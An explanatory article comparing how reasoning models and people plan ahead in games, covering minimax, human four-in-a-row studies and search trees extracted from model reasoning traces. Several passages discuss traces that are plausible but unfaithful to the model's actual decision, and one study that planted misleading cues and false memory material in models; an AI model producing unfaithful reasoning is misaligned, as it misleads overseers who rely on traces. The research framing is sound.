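# Do reasoning models plan ahead? Their written deliberation compared with human lookahead

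## What would count as genuine planning in a language model?

Reasoning models are AI systems that write out a long deliberation before they answer. They often write about possible futures, such as a move in a game, the opponent's likely reply, and the position after that. This sounds much like what people do when they plan. Researchers disagree about whether the models are planning too, or whether they produce text that resembles a plan while something else determines the answer. The question matters in practice because people who oversee these systems would like to predict what a model will do from what it has written.

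### Language models and their reasoning traces

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It adds each token to the text, then runs again on the result to produce the next one. Developers first train the model on a large body of human writing, then adjust it to follow instructions.

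A reasoning model goes through a further stage of training. Early examples are OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), which argues against treating the models' writing as thought, describes how the stage works. The model receives a problem, writes a string of intermediate tokens, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, and ends with an answer. A separate program checks the answer. Training then changes the model's parameters to make sequences with correct answers more likely.

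Developers typically reward only the answer, so training reinforces any trace that ends in the right answer, even if the trace wanders, contains mistakes or has nothing to do with the problem. This is a large part of why people doubt that traces are the deliberation they appear to be.

### Planning as search through future states

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the textbook definition of automated planning as finding a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into one that satisfies a goal. For example, if a package must get from Paris to London, "load the package, drive to London, unload" is a plan, and a planner is an algorithm that finds one.

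Planning against an opponent requires a search tree rather than a fixed sequence of moves, because the right second move depends on the reply to the first. The root of the tree is the current position, each possible move is a branch, and each possible reply is a further branch from that move. A ply is one move by one player. Search depth is the number of plies the search looks ahead, and search breadth is the number of different first moves it considers. A player who examines five first moves and no replies has searched with breadth five and depth one.

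Most games are too large to search every branch to the end, so a search stops at some point and estimates how good the positions it has reached are. This estimate, made without looking further ahead, is called a heuristic value. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, use one for four-in-a-row, where two players place pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns and the first to line up four wins. Their heuristic counts the pairs and triples that a player could still complete, compares them with the opponent's, and gives some credit for pieces near the centre.

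Minimax backup is the rule for carrying these estimates back up to the first move. It assumes that each side plays its best. Where the planner is to move, a position is worth as much as its best continuation; where the opponent is to move, it is worth as much as the continuation that is worst for the planner. With h(s) for the heuristic value of a position s, and s′ for the positions one ply later, the value V(s) is:

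$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{where the search stops} \\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{on the planner's turn} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{on the opponent's turn} \end{cases}$$

A player who chooses myopically skips all this. They apply the heuristic to the position directly after each candidate move, pick the move with the highest score, and ignore later positions, even any they have already worked out.

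A tree with two moves is enough for the two rules to give different results. All values here are from the first player's point of view.

| Move | Value directly after the move | Values after the opponent's possible replies | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 or 1 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.5 |

A myopic player compares 2 with 1 and plays A. A minimax player expects the opponent to answer A with the reply that leads to −3 and B with the one that leads to 0.5, so it plays B.

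Inferring a player's rule from a move is harder than predicting the move from the rule. If the replies to A led to 1.8 and 3, minimax would score A at 1.8 and both rules would choose it, so an observer who saw A would learn nothing about which rule the player used. In the original tree, choosing B doesn't prove that the player used minimax. A player who averaged the replies would score A at −1 and B at 1 and also choose B, as would a player who had seen the position before. Inferring a planning rule from moves therefore requires many positions, including some where the candidate rules choose different moves.

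### Three tests inside the word "genuine"

When people ask whether a model genuinely plans, they may mean any of three things. The first is success, meaning that the model solves tasks that need planning, which a checking program can confirm. The second is structure, meaning that the trace has the form of a search, with alternatives, replies and some evaluation of where they lead. The third is dependence, meaning that the model would have chosen differently if that search had come out differently. Each can hold without the other two, as the small tree shows.

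A correct answer doesn't show that a model planned. A model might have met the position many times in training, write "B looks solid" and play B, the right move, without searching. Models can also solve real planning problems with little lookahead. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, Corrêa and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This method gives a valid plan, though often a needlessly long one, with little need to compare possible futures. Kambhampati and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm. Models trained on search steps from other mazes still found correct paths about as well as models trained on the matching steps.

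Suppose the trace lists both moves and all four replies with their correct values, and the model then plays A because 2 is more than 1. The written search is complete, but the move is still bad, and deleting the replies would not change it. Chen and colleagues report a similar result in four-in-a-row, where models write deep lookahead but choose moves as if they had looked only one move ahead.

A model's choice can depend on its lookahead without the lookahead covering enough possibilities. Suppose a trace considers only move A and one reply, which leads to a value of 1, and the model plays A because of that value. If an experimenter changed the 1 to −3, the model would switch to B, so the lookahead does govern the choice. But the trace follows a single line instead of a tree of possible replies, so it leaves out the damaging reply and the model loses.

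Researchers have tools for all three. To study structure, they convert traces into trees and measure them. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work of this kind, which found more exploration and checking in reasoning models' traces than in those of base models, which lack the extra training. To study dependence, researchers can test which rule best predicts a model's moves. They can also cut passages out of a trace, rerun the model on the rest and see whether the answer changes.

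If an experimenter removes every mention of move A from the reasoning trace and the model stops playing A, the removal may only have taken A off the list of candidates. This would show that the trace affected the choice, but not necessarily that the lookahead did. To isolate the effect of lookahead, the experimenter has to remove the anticipated replies and leave the candidate moves in place.

Dependence is also a matter of degree. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025), experimenters separately planted misleading cues in models' reasoning and false material in their memory. Either could change the final answer. The effect was stronger when both pointed to the same answer, and they counteracted each other when they pointed to different ones. A model's move could likewise depend partly on a written search and partly on recall.

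### Faithfulness and plausibility

The dependence test belongs to the older problem of knowing when an explanation of a model's behaviour is true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that are often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces humans, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's decision. A reasoning trace is therefore faithful to the degree that it reflects what led to the answer.

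Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with an invented system that explains its outputs by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. These explanations would help users, because a sensible-looking one signals a correct output. Yet every explanation is false, since the highlighted text had nothing to do with the decision. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation can only measure plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

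Suppose a model plays A in the two-move tree only because A has the higher immediate value. If it writes "I take the move with the higher immediate value", its trace is faithful, although the choice is myopic. If it instead writes out all four replies and then declares A the best move on balance, its trace is unfaithful, though most readers would probably find it more impressive. Whether a trace is faithful is therefore a separate question from whether the model plans well.

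Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of simply whether it is faithful. Any explanation simplifies, so someone will always find a case where it fails. Nobody has settled how to measure degrees of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, and their indirect measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

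### Plans that never reach the text

A trace can also mislead by leaving things out. To produce a token, the network turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers, but it outputs only the token. Information about a later move could influence the present move through these activations, even if the text never mentions the later move. Planning in the activations rather than in writing is called latent planning.

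There is some evidence that models hold relevant information that they do not write down. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations, to judge whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The probe's average accuracy was 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the models' own stated judgements of the same answers. This falls well short of showing that the models had a plan, because judging an answer is not the same as looking ahead, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

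A model whose trace contains no search may still have planned, and an experiment that deletes text can only test whether the *written* search mattered. But a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before each token, so a long search would have to be spread over many tokens or written out.

### The case against planning, and the case for it

That limit is one of the starting points of the best-known sceptical position. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models cannot plan by themselves and cannot check plans either. They point out that a model takes constant time over each token, whatever the question. No method can always settle in a fixed time whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, yet a model asked this produces its yes or no as fast as any other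 word. They conclude that the answer did not come from principled reasoning.

Kambhampati and colleagues also cite the models' failures. Only about 12% of the plans that GPT-4 wrote could run without error and reach the goal. Performance fell further when the experimenters disguised the names of actions and objects, which leaves the logic intact and makes no difference to a conventional planning program. They infer that the models were approximately retrieving plans from memory, and suspect that more optimistic researchers had mistaken knowledge *about* plans for the ability to make one that works. This mistake can go unnoticed with something like a wedding plan, because the plan looks sensible and nobody will execute it line by line to find the step that fails.

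The position also includes a constructive proposal, called LLM-Modulo. The model suggests a plan, external programs check it against the rules of the task, and their criticisms go back to the model in a new prompt. The loop repeats until a plan passes. Any accepted plan is guaranteed to be correct by the checkers' rules, but whether the loop finds one depends on how good the model's suggestions are.

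I expect the constant-time argument to apply less well to reasoning models, which can use more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens.

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), including Kambhampati, tested o1 and conceded that it looked more like an approximate reasoner, whereas earlier models were approximate retrievers. They added that o1 was costly and still couldn't guarantee a correct plan.

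Those who think the models can plan point to their results in mathematics, programming and games. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 passed the gold-medal threshold on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems without strategies hand-made for that contest. By 2026, when *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* appeared, openly released models had also reached gold-medal level in such competitions. Corrêa and colleagues tested models the way sceptics do, on newly generated planning tasks with a program that checks every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more of the tasks than the best conventional planner in the comparison, and its performance fell only a little when random strings replaced all the names.

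As Chen and colleagues observe, both optimists and sceptics argue mainly from whether models succeed at planning tasks. The sceptics of 2024 cited tasks that models then failed but now pass, and added an argument about what such models could do in principle. Newer results have superseded those failures, including the poor performance on disguised tasks that had seemed to show that models were retrieving solutions. The newer results do not establish that the models search, since a recalled solution or a reliable recipe can also produce a valid plan.

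Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "planning" means. If a planner is any algorithm that finds a plan, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results qualify it as one. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must look ahead explicitly, use the outcomes to evaluate its early decisions, and commit only to the next action before planning again. Playing B because the worst reply to A leads to −3 would meet the first two requirements, while playing B from memory would meet none.

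Kambhampati's group has meanwhile shifted its case to the structure of the intermediate tokens and whether the solution depends on them. Its later work examines whether these tokens lead to the solution in any logically interpretable way, and the maze experiments are its main evidence that they need not. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) recommends that, until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the tokens correspond to internal computation, overseers in safety-critical settings should have a third party verify the solution and should not depend on the trace. This position is compatible with all the medals models have won and all the planning tasks they have solved.

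## How far ahead do people plan?

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, introduced the game on which Chen and colleagues tested language models. They used it to find out whether skilled players look further ahead than novices. Psychologists had argued about this for decades, mostly over chess. Some thought experts search more deeply, while others thought they mainly recognise patterns, so a good move occurs to them without much calculation. The commentary *Searching for answers* (2023) calls this an important debate in both artificial intelligence and psychology. People who argue about language models are divided between the same two explanations, search and recall.

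### The rules, and why the researchers wanted a new game

In four-in-a-row, players can place a piece on any empty square of the four-by-nine board, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the bottom of a column. A player wins by lining up four pieces horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and the game is a draw if the board fills up without such a line.

Chess is so complicated that researchers have struggled to predict individual players' moves. The simpler tasks common in psychology laboratories end after a few steps, which limits how deeply anyone can plan. Four-in-a-row is between the two in complexity. It has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which the game is still going, far too many to search completely, but only a handful of simple patterns matter. It was also new to the participants, so the researchers could watch them improve almost from the start.

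### A program that plays like a person

Van Opheusden and colleagues could not observe planning directly, so they wrote a cognitive model, a program meant to choose moves as a person would, including mistakes. They fitted its ten parameters separately to each participant's moves.

The program starts from a heuristic value for each position, from the black player's point of view:

$$V(s) = w_{\text{centre}}\,V_{\text{centre}}(s) + c_{\text{black}}\sum_i w_i\, n_i(s,\text{black}) - c_{\text{white}}\sum_i w_i\, n_i(s,\text{white}) + \varepsilon$$

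The first term rewards black for having pieces nearer the centre than white's. Each n is the number of times a pattern appears for one player, and each w is the weight the player gives to that pattern. The four patterns are two adjacent pieces with room to complete a line, two separated pieces with empty gaps between and around them, three pieces with the fourth square empty, and four in a row. The factor c depends on whose turn it is, because a player with three in a row can win at once if they move next, but can be blocked if their opponent does. The last term, ε, is random noise, which makes the program's judgement vary as a person's would.

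The program then builds a search tree by best-first search. In each round it follows the line of play that currently looks best for both sides down to its last position. It adds the possible moves from there, scores the new positions, and carries the values back up by minimax. Suppose black's most promising move scores 2.3 at first, and the program then finds a reply by white that lowers the score to 0.3. If another first move now scores higher, the next round works on that one instead. The tree therefore grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere.

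Two rules keep the tree small. The first, pruning, discards any new move that scores too far below the best new move. This reduces computation, but it can remove a move that looks poor at first and would have won later. The second rule ends the search with a fixed probability γ after each round. If γ is 0.02, for example, the search runs for 50 rounds on average, unless the program determines the game's result first.

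If γ is 1, the search ends after a single round and the choice is myopic. The researchers also tested this version to see whether people behave as if they search at all.

To reproduce human blunders, the program also randomly drops some patterns at particular places on the board before each search and leaves them out of every score in the tree. If it drops the finished-four pattern at one place, it scores the move that completes that four too low and may prune it. It can then miss its own winning move or fail to block the opponent's. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret these omissions as lapses of attention. Very occasionally, the program also plays a random move.

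### Does the program describe what people do?

In the first experiment, 40 people played each other without time limits. The researchers fitted the program to part of each person's moves and used it to predict the rest. It predicted the exact square 40.8% of the time. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time even with 20 of the 36 squares already full. The moves it missed may depend on things the program does not capture.

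Van Opheusden and colleagues also compared the model with 22 alternatives and concluded that three components were essential for predicting human choices: the pattern-based value, the tree search and the attentional lapses. The predictions of the versions with and without search differed most in positions where several moves look reasonable and a player has to calculate far ahead to tell them apart. In one such position, the version without search chose a losing move, while the full version chose a move that draws through a forced sequence of ten moves.

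The program also generalized to other tasks. When 40 new participants chose between two moves in positions picked to be difficult, it predicted 58.6% of their choices, against 50% by chance. Its ratings of positions had a correlation of 0.377 with theirs. In a separate test, 30 people who knew the game watched clips and tried to tell human play from the program's. They were right 55.4% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

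All this evidence concerns choices and judgements, which a program can imitate without resembling the thinking behind them. So the researchers also checked how long people took and where they looked. They added a rule that stops the search once further rounds are unlikely to change the decision, then used the size of the resulting tree to predict thinking time, with an average correlation of 0.351. They also tracked the eyes of ten participants, and the squares each person looked at correlated at 0.535 with the squares the program searched. Neither match is close, but the researchers had set the program's parameters from moves alone, so it could easily have failed both tests.

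### What changes with practice

Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions. The researchers refitted the program for each session and extracted three measures. Planning depth is the length, in plies, of the line that the program rates best for both sides. The feature drop rate is the probability of overlooking a pattern. Heuristic quality is how closely a player's quick estimates track the true value of positions.

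Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or roughly one ply between the first session and the last. Participants also overlooked fewer patterns, but their quick estimates got slightly worse. They played faster in the later sessions, so taking longer does not explain the added depth.

Over the same period, their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. A player with a 90-point advantage is expected to score about 63% against the weaker player. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, with a loss of about 7 from poorer estimates. Together these account for roughly 75 points, leaving about 15 unexplained.

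A much larger dataset gave similar results. The company Peak put a version of the game in its mobile app, and the researchers analysed 1,000 randomly selected users who had each played at least 100 games. Planning depth rose by a little under one ply over those games. These users' quick estimates also improved, perhaps because they started out worse than those of the laboratory participants.

The researchers also tried to change planning depth directly by limiting another 30 people to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, people searched deeper but did not play reliably better. Judging by the program, this may be because they overlooked patterns more often at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of searching further. The program does not explain why extra time would make people less attentive.

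| Measure | Five laboratory sessions | 100 games on the app | More time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Overlooked patterns | Fell | Fell | Rose |
| Heuristic quality | Fell slightly | Rose | No reliable change |
| Playing strength | Rose | Rose | No reliable change |

Search depth rose in all three cases, but people got stronger only when they also overlooked patterns less often, which makes it hard to attribute human expertise to depth alone. Practised players searched further, and stronger players tended to plan deeper, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlation between strength and overlooking patterns was slightly stronger, at −0.73. The 36 points credited to planning come from a statistical breakdown, and the one experiment that deliberately changed how far people searched did not change how well they played.

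Deeper search may depend on recognising patterns. In a memory experiment, 19 people who had been through the five sessions and 19 newcomers saw positions for ten seconds and then rebuilt them. In one example, the practised players correctly replaced a three-in-a-row 84% of the time, and the newcomers 42%. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who take in the important patterns more quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper. If so, the two sides in the chess debate were describing parts of the same skill.

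Participants gained their "expertise" in five sessions that included only about three and a half hours of play against the computer, whereas a chess master has practised for years. The researchers expect that knowledge of a position's important features would account for more of an expert's advantage in chess or Go, where many of those features are far from obvious.

### How literally to take "four to six"

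The program best matched individual participants' choices when it planned four to six plies ahead. Five plies cover three of the player's own moves and two replies. This is further than most participants said they looked and than some earlier studies had found.

The figure probably includes moves that people do not hold clearly in mind. The program adds noise at every position it evaluates, and the noise accumulates along a line of play, so its plan is in effect definite for the first few moves and less definite after that. The eye-tracking data fit this pattern. The squares in the program's preferred line helped to predict where people looked as far as the seventh ply, but the link was strongest for the earliest moves.

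The random stopping rule also inflates the figure. The program often keeps searching after its decision has settled, while people are better at stopping when more thought would not help. When the researchers added the rule for stopping early, the estimated depth fell. They could not determine that rule's exact threshold from people's choices, so there is no single corrected number to replace four to six. The evidence that depth increases with practice is stronger, because the increase appeared across a range of thresholds. The link between depth and playing strength also held in every alternative version of the program to which it applied.

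Depth in this sense also mostly reflects how much the program searches, since it depends mainly on the probability of stopping. It is the length of one favoured line in an uneven tree, averaged over thousands of positions, so it cannot be compared directly with the length of the longest line that a language model writes in its reasoning trace.

### Playing a game for the first time

People seem to search much less when a game is completely new. In experiments with over 1,000 people, researchers studied how people reason about board games before they have any experience with them. Almost all of the 121 games were unfamiliar to the participants. Many resembled tic-tac-toe, with changes such as a bigger board, a rule that the first player to complete a line loses, or an extra opening move for the second player.

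In one of these experiments, 302 people played each other immediately after reading the rules, and played each game only once. The researchers compared their 9,892 moves with those of three artificial players. One moved at random, and one searched several moves ahead. The third, a "fast and flat" player, scored each available move by how far it advanced the player's own goal and blocked the opponent's, then chose with some randomness and without searching further. The flat player predicted people's moves best. When the researchers modelled each person's moves as a mixture of the three players, the flat player made up more than half of the mixture for 243 people. Deeper search predicted moves about as well towards the end of games, when having fewer moves left to consider makes calculation easier.

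People can think about how a game might end even if they choose their moves without lookahead. Another 238 people read the rules and, before playing, judged the chances of a first-player win and of a draw. The researchers could reproduce these judgements well by simulating about six complete games of the flat player against itself. These simulations explained 81% of the variation in people's average judgements, compared with 66% for the deeper-searching player. So a person can imagine a few games through to the end while barely searching at each move.

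This is hard to reconcile with the four-in-a-row results, where the estimated depth was about five plies even in the first session. Experience may explain part of the difference, because that first session included half an hour of play, while participants in the other experiment saw each game once. The two research groups also used different models, and the random stopping rule raises the four-in-a-row estimates. At the least, the five-ply figure describes people who have had some practice, so it would be a misleading standard for how people handle an unfamiliar problem.

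### When looking ahead is worth the effort

Planning takes time and effort, so people might reasonably do less of it when it is unlikely to help. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 100 people each. Participants moved down a triangle of treasure chests, going left or right at each row and collecting the points written on each chest they reached. The best first step depends on the chests further down, so looking ahead helps.

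Each experiment made the future unpredictable in a different way. In the first, some chests paid a random number of points regardless of their label. In the second, chests further down could change value after each move. In the third, a participant who pressed left sometimes went right. In all three, people spent less time thinking before their first move as unpredictability rose. The fitted trends imply that this time fell by a third to a half from the most predictable condition to the least.

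That could mean that people looked fewer rows ahead. It could also mean that they looked just as far, but let what they found affect their choice less. Leaving aside occasional random moves, Lei and colleagues model the choice like this:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V_{\text{left}} - V_{\text{right}})}}$$

Here V is the value a person assigns to each side after looking ahead, and β is how sensitive their choice is to the difference between the two values. If left is better by 2 points and β is 1, the person goes left 88% of the time. If β drops to 0.25, they go left 62% of the time, even though they looked just as far ahead and found the same values.

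The models that fitted best kept the depth limit constant and let β fall as unpredictability rose. Lei and Ma (2024), from the same group, had used the same kind of task in *Uncertainty affects planning effort, but not plans* and had instead concluded that people planned less deeply under greater unpredictability. But their models held β fixed and let depth vary, so a change in β could only show up as a change in depth. *Human planning in stochastic environments*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, also reported that depth fell.

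This is a warning about any planning depth inferred from choices, because the effect of a factor missing from the model can be misread as the effect of another. Van Opheusden and colleagues checked for a related confusion in four-in-a-row and found that their method could distinguish deeper planning from changes in the weights a player gives to the patterns, but they could not rule out that people also use patterns missing from the program.

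Lei and colleagues also found that people did not work out the odds. The best-fitting models treated the labels on the chests as certain, and people leaned towards higher numbers even when every label was meaningless. They seem to have made the problem manageable by ignoring the randomness, and to have put less effort into it when randomness was high.

Psychologists use the term "resource rationality" for the idea that people trade the benefits of thinking against its costs. In its simplest form, a planner thinks for as long as this improves:

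$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward from the chosen plan}] - c \times (\text{number of thinking steps})$$

where c is the cost of one step. If c is high, or if more thinking is unlikely to change the plan, the rational choice is to stop early, so a shallow search isn't necessarily a failure to plan.

To test this idea, researchers have made the thinking steps visible. In one task, participants choose a three-step route through a web of locations with hidden gains and losses. They can click on a location to see its gain or loss, but must wait three seconds after each click. The clicks stand in for thinking about possible futures. There are only eight possible routes but over 2.7 billion possible click sequences, so researchers can infer very little about how someone planned from the route alone.

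People changed their approach when the structure of the rewards changed, and their clicks were broadly consistent with the best possible trade-off between reward and cost. No single rule, such as always searching the most promising route first, explained what they did. But they were not perfectly rational, since they tended to inspect locations in the order they would pass through them, even when they could start anywhere.

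### Can people say how they plan?

The four-in-a-row players reported looking less far ahead than the program estimated, so either the program's estimates or the players' reports are wrong. Psychologists have long disputed how much to trust such reports.

Much of the early evidence on how far ahead chess players plan came from what they said. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players, including some of the best in the world, to think aloud while they chose a move. The strongest players found better moves, but their spoken analysis was not much deeper than that of weaker players. This finding became one of the main reasons to think that chess skill depends on recognising patterns. The finding supports that conclusion only if what players say aloud accurately reflects how far they search.

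In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their own choices. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings that were actually identical. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by giving a reason that sounds likely, much as an outside observer would. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, such explanations are plausible but not faithful.

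Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what they are asked to report and when. People can accurately say what they are thinking during a task, because they are already attending to that information. If they explain afterwards why they did something, or how they usually do it, they have to reconstruct the answer and may get it wrong. Even a good think-aloud record is incomplete, since a move may come to mind through quick recognition, with no intermediate thoughts to describe.

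By this standard, de Groot's records are better evidence than a four-in-a-row player's general impression of how far they look ahead, though the records would still miss any search too fast to put into words. The players' lower figures and the program's higher ones may also be partly compatible, because a player asked about their plans could reasonably count only the first few concrete moves and not the vaguer ones that follow.

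Ericsson and Simon's case for trusting think-aloud records rests on a theory of human attention and memory. It therefore gives no direct reason to trust a language model's reasoning trace, although the trace looks like a think-aloud record because the model writes it before giving its answer.

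## How deeply do models search in their written reasoning?

Reasoning models write down at least some of the moves they consider, so Chen and colleagues could build search trees from that text. Van Opheusden and colleagues, who studied people, had to infer the search from the moves their participants played.

### The tournament

Chen and colleagues ran a tournament in which 27 models all played each other. Each pair played four games and took turns going first, for a total of 1,404 games. At each turn, the model received the rules, the current board and its colour, and had to answer with a move. The board was given as a line of text in which, for example, "3WB4" describes a row with three empty squares, a white piece, a black piece and four more empty squares.

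The developers of 13 entrants, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, release only summaries of the reasoning, which leave out intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues therefore analysed the reasoning traces of the other 14. These entrants produced 9,696 traces over the 1,092 games in which at least one of them played. Most are from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM families. OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS-120B counts as two of the 14 because it played at two levels of reasoning effort. A few, such as Llama 3.3 70B, are ordinary language models without extra training in reasoning.

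### From a trace to a tree

Suppose that a model playing Black writes this invented trace, giving each square as its row and column, counted from zero:

> If I play (1,4), White has to block at (1,5), and then I can play (2,4). White might also answer at (0,2). Another idea is (2,6). There is already a white piece at (3,3).

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge, which reads a trace and lists every move the player considered, with each reply placed under the move it answers. For this trace, the correct tree is:

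```
current position
├── (1,4)  Black's candidate
│   ├── (1,5)  White's reply
│   │   └── (2,4)  Black's next move
│   └── (0,2)  White's reply
└── (2,6)  Black's candidate
```

The breadth is two because Black considers two first moves, and the depth is three because the longest line has three plies. The square (3,3) is missing because Black mentions it only to describe the board. Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple program that picked out every coordinate, but it could not separate considered moves from squares mentioned only as description. It found an average of 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human reader found 6.3 considered moves.

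The judge had instructions to include every first move a model proposed, even one it rejected immediately, but to leave out any move without a definite square. If Black had written "(1,4) creates two threats, so White can't stop me", the judge would have recorded a depth of one, even though that conclusion depends on White's reply and Black's next move. Extracted depth therefore measures how far ahead a model spells out its moves, and may miss lookahead that the model sums up in a phrase.

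To check the judge, a human annotator drew trees by hand for 140 traces, ten from each model. Chen and colleagues compared each pair of trees with this formula:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn one tree into the other}}{\text{number of moves in the larger tree}}$$

The judge's trees had an average similarity of 0.956 to the annotator's. The trees matched exactly in 75% of traces, and their maximum depth matched in 98.6%. For comparison, if the judge had left White's reply at (0,2) out of the five-move tree in the example, the tree would need one edit to correct, for a similarity of 0.8.

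The judge missed more of the annotator's moves further down the tree, finding 97.3% of them at depth one but only 83.7% at depth four. It also added deep moves that the annotator had not found, so the totals at depth three or beyond were close, at 158 moves for the judge and 164 for the annotator. The judge's mistakes therefore can't explain why most of the trees are shallow.

### Many candidates, few replies

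Chen and colleagues measured the longest line in each trace and averaged the lengths for each model. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78 across models. A model with an average of 1.00 listed possible moves and wrote essentially nothing about what might follow them.

The annotator counted 800 first moves, 186 replies by the opponent, and 164 moves further ahead in the 140 traces. Even if each reply answered a different first move, more than three-quarters of the first moves had no reply. A typical tree was therefore a list of possible first moves, with a line of analysis for one or two of them.

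Models that wrote larger search trees won more often, and this was also true within model families, such as the DeepSeek models. GPT-OSS-120B also searched more and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. Since the network was the same at both settings, Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that more search improves play. The comparison is good evidence that more deliberation improves play, but a model that writes more can also check the board more carefully, so the gain may not come from the larger tree.

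Chen and colleagues then used a regression to separate breadth from depth. Each coefficient shows how the win rate changes with one measure while the other stays the same. The coefficient for breadth was 0.075 (p = 0.0025), meaning that a link at least this strong would appear about once in 400 times if breadth were unrelated to winning. The coefficient for depth was −0.015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.82). They conclude that the stronger models did better mainly because they considered more candidates.

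The result for breadth is fairly strong, but the one for depth is weak. The sample had only 14 models, some of them closely related. Models that searched more widely also tended to search more deeply, so the two effects are hard to separate. If the regression used all 14 models, the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for depth of roughly −0.16 to 0.13. The upper end is larger than the coefficient for breadth, so deeper search may help too. The models also differ in training and general ability, and a better model might both list more candidates and choose better among them.

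### Why considering more moves might help

In four-in-a-row, a player can lose by overlooking a single square. If White has three in a row and the fourth square is empty, Black has to fill that square unless Black can win immediately. A model playing Black will still lose if its trace examines three other moves five plies deep but never mentions the block. A trace that lists a dozen moves without any replies is more likely to include it.

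Another of Chen and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They fitted a scoring rule to each model's moves, similar to the one van Opheusden and colleagues used for people, and checked which of the rule's settings predicted winning. The only one that did was the weight given to the opponent's threats relative to the model's own, with higher weights predicting more wins.

Something similar seems to be true of people. Their playing strength was at least as closely related to overlooking fewer patterns as to planning further ahead. But Chen and colleagues have not shown directly that broad search wins games by preventing oversights. They have published the game logs, so other researchers could check how often a losing model's trace left out the move that would have prevented the loss.

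### Does broad search help in other tasks?

No other group appears to have repeated the tournament, so the closest checks are studies of other tasks. In most of these, the branches of the tree are different attempts at a solution rather than possible futures. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) describes a model that extends a partial solution, abandons it if it fails, and goes back to try another. Depth in such a tree is the number of steps in a solution, so it can't be compared with depth in plies.

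*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models on mathematics problems and on the Game of 24, where the player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one answer is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The mathematics problems usually have one or two routes to the answer, while the Game of 24 often requires trying many combinations.

Zeng and colleagues measured how far apart a model's successive attempts were in the tree. The distance is short if the model keeps 8 ÷ 8 and changes only the later steps, and longer if it starts again with 7 × 8. In the Game of 24, this distance was one of the best predictors of a correct answer. In the mathematics problems, by far the best predictor was the share of a model's attempts that were correct, though that is close to a measure of success.

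They also had two models write three traces for each Game of 24 problem, and kept the answer from the trace that searched most widely. Compared with a majority vote among the three answers, this method raised accuracy from 76% to 82% for QwQ-32B and from 77% to 84% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Unlike the regression across the tournament, these comparisons hold the model constant, so differences in general ability between models can't explain the gains.

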